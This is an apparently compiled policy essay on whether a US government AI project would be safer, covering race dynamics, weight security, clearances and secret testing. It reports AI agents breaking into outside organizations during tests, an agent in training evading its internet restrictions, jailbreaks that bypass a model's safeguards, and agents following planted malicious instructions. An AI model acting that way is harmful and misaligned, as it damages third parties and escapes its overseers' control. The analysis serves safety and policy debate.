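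Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs. If both states hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. For a state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one ninth, so with these numbers a state needs only modest confidence that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman therefore think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

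A supporter of a government project can dispute the payoffs. A president who expects to control superintelligence and gain lasting dominance from it might value winning alone at 12 instead of 2. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does, so trusting the other side doesn't remove the reason to race. The game the two states are playing depends on what their leaders believe about the danger, which a mathematical argument can't settle.

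Armstrong and his colleagues found that teams take fewer risks when they know less about each other, while Katzke and Futerman want states to be able to see each other's data centers. These views are compatible because they concern different information. Armstrong's model assumes that every team is already racing, so the information is about how close the race is, whereas Katzke and Futerman want each government to be able to check whether the other is racing at all. A secret state project might lead its rival to take fewer risks, but it would also make an agreement to stop much harder to reach.

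### What if the rival attacks?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a rival wouldn't let an American project finish. It describes the commission's plan as a compound in the desert, visible to satellites, with the declared aim of dominating everyone else. China could expect either American dominance or an American accident, so it would try to disable the project. It might begin with spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or the weights, then attack cooling systems and power plants, and use missiles as a last resort. Burying the data centers would take years longer and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and it wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

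They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they hope it would deter both sides from trying for a monopoly. If they are right, a government project might well stop, but out of fear of sabotage rather than the caution its supporters expect. Secret sabotage would also make the safety evidence less reliable, because an engineer who found strange behavior in a model would have to wonder whether it came from a design flaw or a foreign agency.

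Supporters of a government project can answer that a rival would have the same motive to attack a private company close to superintelligence, and that a government can defend a data center better. That is fair, but a national project with military aims is still more alarming to other countries than a company selling software. Katzke and Futerman add that both weak and strong security cause problems. If spies can get in, the rival keeps pace and the project has no lead that would let it slow down for safety, but keeping spies out gives the rival more reason to use force.

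### The Manhattan Project after Germany dropped out

The Manhattan Project is the obvious test of whether a state project stops once its race is over. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. German officials had decided against a full-scale attempt in 1942, but the Allies didn't know it. Early in 1944, British intelligence began to doubt that Germany was doing any large-scale work. That November, an American mission called Alsos found much firmer evidence when it seized German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb.

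Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left around the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. The others carried on and tested the first bomb on July 16, 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

Rotblat asked his colleagues why they stayed and reported their answers in a 1985 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Leaving the Bomb Project*. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

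The officials in charge had found other uses for the bomb long before Strasbourg. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed dropping the first one on a Japanese fleet. Rotblat recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. A government AI project could also outlast its original purpose. Even if China stopped competing, the agencies using the American model for hacking or intelligence would still want the next version.

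This is good evidence that a state may not abandon a powerful weapon when the original reason for it disappears. It is weaker evidence about safety, because nobody was asking Groves to delay a bomb that might malfunction. The project did face one such safety question in 1942, when some of the physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That case favors the supporters, because Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said he would have stopped work if the chance had been above about three in a million.

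Hendrycks and colleagues hold this up as a standard for AI, though they date the worry to after Germany's defeat. That date can't be right if Compton's account is accurate, because in the remark Katzke and Futerman quote, he preferred "the slavery of the Nazis" to any chance of ending humanity. He was apparently ready to stop while he still thought Germany might win, which is what supporters hope a government project would do. But he told the story in a 1959 magazine interview, and he never had to stop because the calculations had come out in favor of going ahead.

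### Companies that paused while competing

In 2026 several AI companies stopped some of their work while their competitors carried on. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused for two weeks a kind of training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. After Anthropic's models broke into three organizations during badly configured tests, the company halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

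OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. The company paused all other training, testing and operation in which its most capable models could use tools, and said it would resume only when it was confident in new safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its limits. Anthropic had released a new model the same month, and Google announced one two days after that report.

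Companies can stop despite competition, but the evidence suggests that competition makes stopping harder and pauses shorter. The pauses came after something had gone wrong, and the ones with known lengths lasted weeks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its big training run, although it had just rated the model's hacking abilities as critical, the top level on its own scale. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should coordinate its speed, which suggests that companies find it hard to slow down alone.

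The companies found stopping easier partly because they gave up only a few weeks and one product launch, while the Manhattan Project's leaders would have had to give up the bomb. But OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident secret. A government project that tested its agents on closed networks, with no customers or competitors watching, would have fewer people pressing it to stop.

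## Does state-grade security make frontier AI safer?

Governments have long experience of guarding secrets, so protecting models from theft is probably the most useful thing they can offer a frontier developer. Theft is a safety problem because the thief escapes the developer's controls. Heron's maker could not filter requests to a stolen copy, ban the people using it or repair its flaws. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, anyone with the weights could remove such safeguards and pass the model on.

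A stolen model is also cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the nonprofit research organization RAND, cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no theft of a closed model's weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. However, Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024 leaked online after the companies had shared them with selected outsiders. The lack of known thefts isn't very reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by the most capable states.

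### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It then defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
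| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, restricted software for using the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
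| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, eight independent layers of security |

The SL4 hardware limit on outgoing data relies on the weights being large. Suppose Heron's weights fill two terabytes. Over a connection carrying 1.25 gigabytes a second, a thief could copy them in 27 minutes. If the hardware lets out only one megabyte a second, which is plenty for text answers, copying them would take 23 days, during which someone may notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a similar approach, which aims to slow a secret theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

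In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible". Off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and several of the necessary measures had yet to be developed. SL5 also required protection as strong as that given to Top Secret intelligence. RAND therefore expected a company to need help from the national security community to achieve it fully.

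The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. The upper levels are informed guesses. RAND defined SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop top-priority state operations, which is weaker wording than it used for the other levels.

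### What companies and governments have reached since

Some companies have promised roughly SL3. Anthropic began applying its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. It covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods, according to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It does not cover state attackers who specifically target Anthropic's weights, for whom Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later. The *International AI Safety Report* noted that other developers have made no public security commitments. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which would fail SL2.

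The SL5 Task Force, an industry group, published a first draft standard in March 2026. The group wants frontier companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Companies would keep model weights in small "enclaves" inside a research network with no outside connection. Some of the hardware isn't ready. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and their security design doesn't account for physical attacks.

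A model sold to the public needs some connection to its customers, so RAND called for more research into how a company could serve such a model at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory that uses its best model internally to automate AI research.

Governments have published less about their own progress. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new standards for high-security data centers to serve the military and intelligence agencies. American agencies already run commercial models on classified networks, but this protects only the agencies' copies. The company keeps its own copy elsewhere, and an attacker would have reason to target whichever copy is easier to reach.

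### What the state can add

A company can build most of a protected site itself. The SL5 draft adapts published American rules for intelligence facilities, including requirements for shielded rooms, almost no windows, and pairs of interlocking doors that admit one person at a time. Under the draft, the company's security chief approves the site instead of a government official.

Vetting staff is harder for a company than for a government. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose a private version of the government's clearance questionnaire, but an employer can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use, which don't include intelligence files. They call their scheme the best private approximation of a clearance and leave open whether it is good enough. If it isn't, companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legislation.

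Counterintelligence, the work of catching foreign spies, depends on powers that only a state has. In 2022, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying files about the company's AI chips and data centers to a personal account. The FBI arrested him nearly two years later, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026. Google could have fired him but could not have searched his home or jailed him. Because the arrest came long after he had taken the files, the case is better evidence that a state can punish theft than that it can prevent it.

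An intelligence agency might prevent a theft by overhearing the plan and warning the company. RAND's interviews suggest that agencies know about many attacks that companies never hear of. But agencies also miss some attacks. In 2020 a private security firm, FireEye, discovered the SolarWinds operation, in which Russian hackers had spent months inside the networks of several US government departments.

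Governments have also lost dangerous tools. In 2017, hackers calling themselves the Shadow Brokers published attack software from the National Security Agency, which criminals or hostile states could then use. The WannaCry attack used one of those tools to infect about 200,000 computers in 150 countries. RAND cites breaches at American intelligence agencies as a reminder that heavy spending on security doesn't guarantee it.

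Isolation may help with a different danger, a model breaking out. A network with no outside connection would have made it much harder for OpenAI's agents to reach Hugging Face, and a limit on outgoing data could stop a model from copying itself elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues expect defenses against states to overlap substantially with defenses against a disobedient model, though their draft contains nothing specific to disobedient models.

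### Clearances, nationality and slower research

A new Top Secret clearance for an American contractor now takes 243 days on average, and a Secret clearance takes 197, according to government figures that ClearanceJobs reported. Investigators spend 97 days on a Top Secret case, and officials then take another 126 to decide it.

The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the government's Performance Accountability Council, gives a more encouraging figure of 60 days for investigating the most sensitive cases, down from 157. But that figure covers only the fastest 90 percent of cases and excludes the time taken to make the final decision. Pending investigations also rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that average times for a first Top Secret clearance increased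 between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

The council estimates that about 80 percent of people start work sooner, after a preliminary decision based on quick checks such as fingerprints. Only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate. A new employee may still have to wait for the final decision before seeing the most sensitive material.

Eight months is a long delay in AI. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

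Many researchers can't apply for a security clearance, because the United States normally gives them only to its citizens. Foreigners with rare skills can sometimes get limited access, but not to Top Secret information. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38 percent of the top researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, while 37 percent had taken it in the United States. These figures are several years old and don't measure citizenship, and some of the researchers have since become Americans. Still, a project that required clearances for everyone would probably lose a large share of the field's best people, including some who work on safety.

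The researchers who remained would work more slowly. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does, need direct access to the weights, so under the SL5 draft they would work inside an enclave. Nobody may write and run code interactively there, and someone must test and sign every program before it runs. These rules would prevent a researcher from running fifty quick experiments in an afternoon to understand why Heron falls for an attack split into small steps.

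Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examine how to protect methods as well as weights. At their fourth security level, companies would restrict foreign travel, review publications and plant deliberate misinformation to identify leakers. Planting misinformation could be a nuisance in safety work, where people need to trust each other's measurements. At the fifth level, companies would ban remote work on protected methods, and staff might live on site. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that such measures would be costly, but disagreed about when the protection was worth it.

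### What the workers at Oak Ridge didn't know

Need-to-know rules nearly caused a disaster during the Manhattan Project, according to the physicist Richard Feynman's 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was separating uranium-235, the kind that can explode, from ordinary uranium. Its senior staff knew what they were separating but not how a bomb worked, the workers below them knew less, and the Army wanted to keep it that way.

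Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong, so Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, insisted on visiting. He saw workers moving a large container of uranium dissolved in water and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. When they said they would, he asked whether it might explode, a possibility nobody there had considered.

Army officers had considered the risk of an accidental chain reaction, but they assumed it would take as much uranium as a bomb, and the plant would never have that much in one place. They didn't know that water reduces the amount needed. A chain reaction happens when neutrons from one splitting atom split others, and water slows neutrons, making them much better at splitting uranium-235. A bare metal sphere of nearly pure uranium-235 needs about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, but in water less than one kilogram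 can be enough. The radiation could kill anyone nearby, though there wouldn't be an explosion like a bomb's.

Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had his physicists calculate how much material the plant could safely keep together, and sent Feynman to explain. Oppenheimer expected the Army to object, so he told Feynman to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for safety unless the plant's staff knew how the danger arose. The officer in charge thought for a few minutes and agreed. After Feynman taught the engineers about neutrons, they learned to do the calculations themselves and redesigned the plant.

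Feynman was a gifted storyteller recalling these conversations thirty years later, so they were probably less neat than he made them. But the mistake is plausible. Need-to-know requires someone to decide what each worker needs to know, and that person can decide correctly only if they already understand the danger. The officers at Oak Ridge thought they did. Segrè found the problem by luck while visiting for another reason, and the rule was relaxed only because a director was willing to refuse responsibility.

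Knowing about the danger did not prevent a later accident. In 1958, uranium solution and then water drained into a drum at one of the Oak Ridge plants, causing a chain reaction that irradiated eight workers.

A classified AI project could easily repeat the wartime mistake. One team might know that Heron can carry out an attack in small, harmless-looking steps, while another connects it to a network, assuming its filter works. The highest level of protection described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would bar anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. That limits what a spy can steal, but it also rules out a visitor like Segrè. A project with such rules would need a few safety staff who could enter every compartment, and a standing duty to tell operators about any hazard in the equipment they use.

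### Securing only part of the work

A developer could strictly protect its weights and its most dangerous methods while leaving most safety research open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow a company to protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. Weights are well suited to strict protection because they are huge files that can stay in one place. A method may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so guarding it means restricting what people say, where they travel and whom they meet.

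The middle course would also make clearances easier to manage. If software lets researchers use the weights without being able to copy them, perhaps a few dozen people would need direct access, and the government could vet them thoroughly. Foreign researchers could continue most other work. Safety teams at different companies could still exchange test methods, accident reports and experiments on openly available models.

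The obvious weakness is that a rival who steals good methods can train its own model. Weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them. And safety research sometimes produces valuable methods. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and later helped make chatbots commercially successful. Someone would have to review the difficult cases, and an anxious reviewer could restrict most of them.

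Some critics of a Manhattan Project for AI think states need to control even less. A stealth bomber depends on electricity, steel and computing, yet governments leave those industries mostly open and keep the bomber secret by guarding the last few steps of production. They argue that a general AI model is like electricity, in that an army would combine it with secret data, tools and plans, and would only have to guard those.

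This is a good argument about military applications, because a foreign army that obtained an ordinary commercial model would not learn how the Pentagon uses it. It is weaker as an argument about the danger from stolen weights. A model like Heron gets its ability to write attack code from training, which comes early and costs the most. A thief who takes the weights can skip the last steps, which include adding the filter, and building tools around a model is cheap compared with training one.

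The weights of a dangerous model need strong protection even if most of the industry stays open. Government vetting and intelligence warnings seem worth the delay for the few people who handle those weights. The case for requiring security clearances across a whole laboratory is much weaker, because that would exclude many of the people who find flaws, and the methods might leak anyway.

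## What happens when the government's safety tests are secret?

Almost nobody gains from seeing a dangerous model's weights except people who want to run it. It is harder to decide whether safety tests should be secret, because a test gets worse once developers have seen the questions, but people who see none of the test have to take the tester's word for the result. The US government's main test of frontier models measures how good they are at hacking, and the government keeps most of that test secret.

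### Heron and Executive Order 14409

President Trump ordered the test on June 2, 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark (a standardized test for AI models) and a voluntary framework for using it. If the company that makes Heron, the imaginary model with the leaky filter, decided to take part, this is roughly what would happen:

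1. While Heron is still in development, the company asks the government whether it is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability passes a set threshold.
2. Officials assess Heron with the classified benchmark. The company may not know what score would make Heron a covered model.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes the decision after consulting other security and science officials.
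4. If Heron is covered, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" get it.
5. The company and the government choose those partners together. A power company, for example, could use Heron to find holes in its own systems before criminals can.
6. The company releases Heron to everyone else. The order doesn't say how long the partners should have it first.

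The company can skip all of this. But the order's clause against mandatory licensing limits only the section on frontier models, so officials kept their other powers, including export controls, which they used on Anthropic ten days later.

The benchmark measures what a model can do, which is only part of the evidence needed for a safety case. Heron could score high enough to be covered and still be safe to sell if its filter worked. It could also score below the threshold and still help someone make a biological weapon, because the benchmark tests only hacking.

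### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the AI framework by August 1. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House then declined to describe it. The benchmark and thresholds are classified. The framework itself isn't, but the White House has kept it private. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

Stan (2026) says in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller companies and developers of open models were mostly left out of the previews. That seems backwards for safety. Developers who publish their weights have more need to know the rules in advance because they can't recall the weights if officials raise a problem after launch, whereas a company like Heron's can switch off its service.

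At the end of August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The order provides for access only to covered models, and companies can refuse even that.

By September 10 the framework was still unpublished. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that neither the government nor the companies have to release results, or even say whether a company took part. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and he called the process "productive". OpenAI had rated Astra's hacking abilities as critical, so it was the kind of model the order was meant for. But nobody can tell from Altman's remark how Astra scored or whether the testers asked for changes.

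A month later, there were still no public criteria for selecting the trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The government does sometimes announce a conclusion. CNA reported that in December, after officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord, the White House repeated its assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Banks that rely on encryption would presumably also need to know how officials reached that conclusion.

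### Questions, thresholds, results and participation

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. Leaked questions usually make a model look better than it is, because it can learn the answers. In a test of dangerous abilities, they can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose Heron can really complete 40 percent of the hacking tasks, and the threshold is 35 percent. If a quarter of the tasks leak and the company trains Heron to refuse those, its score becomes:

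0.75 × 40% = 30%

Heron now escapes the extra scrutiny, although it is just as capable at everything else. The company might not intend to cheat, since training a model to refuse known attacks is normal safety work. Realistic tasks can also teach attackers something, especially if they involve unrepaired weaknesses.

The argument for hiding the threshold is weaker than the argument for hiding the test questions. A company that knew the threshold was 35 percent might hold a model's performance just below it, and a foreign government could learn what level of ability worries the NSA. But without the questions, the number would do little to help an attacker. Hiding it also hurts honest companies because, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out, developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered. The firm adds that classified criteria won't go through the public comment that federal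 standards usually get. Outsiders also couldn't tell if officials moved the threshold to help a favored company.

Results sometimes need to stay secret for a while. If a tester finds a way around Heron's filter, the company needs time to fix the filter before criminals find out. This is a stronger reason to delay publishing the tester's method than to delay publishing the score.

Companies have a decent commercial reason to hide participation before a launch, since competitors would learn from news of a government test that a new model is close. It is hard to think of a good reason to hide it after the launch. If companies can announce a review when it suits them and otherwise say nothing, "we submitted our model to the government" starts to sound like a seal of approval, even though the public doesn't know whether the model did well. Officials also seem unsure about the secrecy. According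 to The Cairo Review, the Commerce Department put up a page about the May testing agreements and soon took it down.

### The argument over publication

In September, 28 organizations asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework. They included conservative and libertarian groups such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, and groups on the left such as the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, accepts that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts. The signers want to see the standards, requirements, structure and "operational details".

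They argue that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needs to read it before writing its own rules. Their request is fairly modest, since the government could meet most of it without revealing any test questions.

A Semafor columnist partly defends the White House. He agrees that nobody would accept secret tests for medicines or cars, but he thinks critics are wrong to suspect officials of hiding a good safety standard, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". Nobody knows how to certify a large language model as safe, and private companies know more about the subject than the government does. He thinks the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep secret anyway.

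He may well be right about the framework's purpose. But if he is, the framework provides much less safety assurance than a phrase like "government review" suggests, and officials should say so openly. An early look at Astra could help the NSA prepare defenses without showing that Astra is safe for anyone else to use.

### What classified knowledge can add

The best example of useful secrecy comes from nuclear weapons. In August 2025, Anthropic described a classifier it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American nuclear stockpile. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, and this one is meant to separate requests for help with a bomb from questions about nuclear power, medicine or history.

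Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic could have built the classifier alone. Much of what the NNSA's experts know about which questions are worrying is classified, and privacy rules prevent Anthropic from simply giving the government its users' conversations. So the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that was not too sensitive to share with Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial queries, and the NNSA checked the classifier's answers against the correct labels.

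The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the queries about weapons and raised no false alarms, and its overall accuracy was about 96 percent. Its only errors were therefore the 5.2 percent of weapons queries it missed, which made up about 4 percent of all test queries. This means around three quarters of the test queries were harmful (4 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.77), but among real users, nearly everyone who asks about nuclear physics is harmless.

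That matters for the false alarms. If the test had 300 queries, 75 of them harmless, a result of no false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4 percent. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 40,000 false alarms, which would make any real bomb-maker hard to find.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic began using it. While nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged conversations that only discussed current events. A second system, which summarized groups of conversations so that reviewers could see them in context, showed that these were harmless. The classifier also caught some of the company's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

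This was a good use of government secrets. The NNSA contributed knowledge that no civilian laboratory could lawfully have gathered, and Anthropic published the error rates, so outsiders can do calculations like those above and object to the test. They still can't check whether the list of warning signs omits a route to a bomb. They have to trust the NNSA on that, which is probably reasonable because there are few better judges and publishing the list would help people trying to build a bomb.

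Thousands of people outside government are experts in hacking, and they could find mistakes in an NSA benchmark if they were allowed to see how it works.

### Tests that governments publish

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes results for named models. In April 2026 it reported on Mythos Preview, a predecessor of the Anthropic models that the US government restricted in June. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

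The institute also explained why the result might exaggerate the danger. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. So a reader could learn that Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier models, but that the test hadn't shown it could break into a well-defended company. A pass or fail from the NSA would leave out this sort of information, and publishing it wouldn't help a criminal much.

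When naming a model would cause trouble, UK AISI can publish results without the name. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, combined results from many unnamed models. The institute found universal jailbreaks (techniques that get around a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests) in every system it tested, but they were getting harder to find. For biological misuse, experts needed about 10 minutes to find one in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

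The British approach has limits. UK AISI relies on companies for access, decides for itself what to publish, keeps many of its tasks and attack methods private, and can't stop a release. But publication hasn't driven companies away. Anthropic let the institute test its next models after the Mythos Preview report, and Altman has said that working closely with the US and UK safety institutes will become more important.

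American officials have also published test results. In 2024 the US and UK institutes jointly reported on their pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2025 CAISSI, then called CAISI, published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. It found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. That finding was useful, but readers would have more reason to trust the center if it published equally harsh findings about American companies.

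CAISSI's newer work shows that a tester can keep questions secret and still publish results. Its first benchmark with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for legitimate work or for weapons. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that experts wrote the questions and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Scale kept the data private so that models couldn't learn it.

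The roughly 30 frontier models tested typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. Even when a model identified a question as one that might be dangerous, it usually answered anyway. Models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, contrary to what the researchers had expected. A developer could use that finding to improve a model without seeing the 600 questions.

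### Adding a second tester

Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models pass a threshold that the NSA helped to set. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the agencies involved can catch mistakes. It wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centers to assess the models. These centers, such as MITRE's national security center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, work for the government under long-term agreements and already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances.

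The centers couldn't take money from AI companies, so they would gain nothing from a particular verdict. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision. The government already buys cloud services in much the same way, with an outside assessor examining the service and officials deciding whether to approve it. The federation acknowledges that adding an assessor would take time and money, but thinks the centers' existing contracts would keep the cost manageable.

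This would help with one problem, because an engineer at Lincoln Laboratory could notice a broken task or a badly chosen threshold without disclosing any secrets. The public would still see nothing, and the review would do less about the agencies' own interests. The centers get much of their income from the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. The NSA also reportedly uses one of Anthropic's models for hacking, so it is testing products that it may want for itself.

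Under the federation's other proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. A water company refused early access to Heron could then compare itself with the criteria and complain. Now, it can't tell whether officials turned it down for poor security or for some worse reason.

### The restriction on Fable 5

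On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't separate them from its other users, so it switched both models off for everyone.

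The government used export control law, and its letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that officials had described a possible jailbreak only verbally. The company believed it had found the report behind the order. In that report, someone had asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and it identified a few minor, already known weaknesses.

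Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses without any jailbreak. It also said that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch and had found no universal jailbreak. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak was enough to recall a model, nobody in the industry could release anything. But it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, as long as a law set out a transparent process for using that power.

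According to the government, a "trusted partner" had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and give it the abilities of Mythos. In *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Gold (2026) identified the partner as Amazon. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and runs many of its models, so it had little obvious reason to invent a problem, although it also sells its own models.

In late June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos to a few approved organizations, after the two sides worked on what Gold calls "undisclosed risks". On June 30, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, even though the government had just disclaimed any power to approve models before release.

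The government and Anthropic disagree about how much the jailbreak helped an attacker, and a fairly simple experiment could settle that. Testers would give the same hacking tasks to Fable with the jailbreak, Fable without it, Mythos, and GPT-5.5. The government was right if the jailbroken Fable did about as well as Mythos, and Anthropic was right if it did no better than GPT-5.5. Officials could have published the four scores without revealing the technique, but no such comparison was public when the controls ended. Anthropic was also keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and might have been able to say whether anyone had used this one.

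Outsiders could confirm that the order existed and that the models went offline and came back, but not that Fable had a serious flaw or that anyone repaired it. The Cairo Review mentions that officials may have had classified information about Chinese access to Mythos, but considers this unlikely to have been the main reason for the order. With so little evidence available, it is hard to rule out any explanation.

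Officials can fairly defend the first few days of silence, because an emergency is a bad time to publish a jailbreak. If Amazon had found a serious one, describing it on June 12 would have revealed it to a very large number of users. This defense is much less convincing after June 30, when officials were satisfied that the model could go back on sale.

The episode also raises doubts about whether government testing can be relied on to catch problems before release. By Anthropic's account, American officials had helped test Fable for weeks, but after the launch a private company reported something that alarmed the officials. Either the official tests had missed a real danger, or officials overreacted to a minor finding. Future officials would want to know which, as would the next company deciding whether a government test means its model is ready.

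## Does secrecy hide failures?

Secrecy has hidden failures in the past. Soviet, American and British officials all kept serious failures at nuclear sites, or the explanations for them, from the public for decades, sometimes for more than thirty years. In 2026, AI companies took between ten days and about four months to admit that their agents had broken into other people's computers. This comparison overstates the difference, because nobody can count the failures that are still secret.

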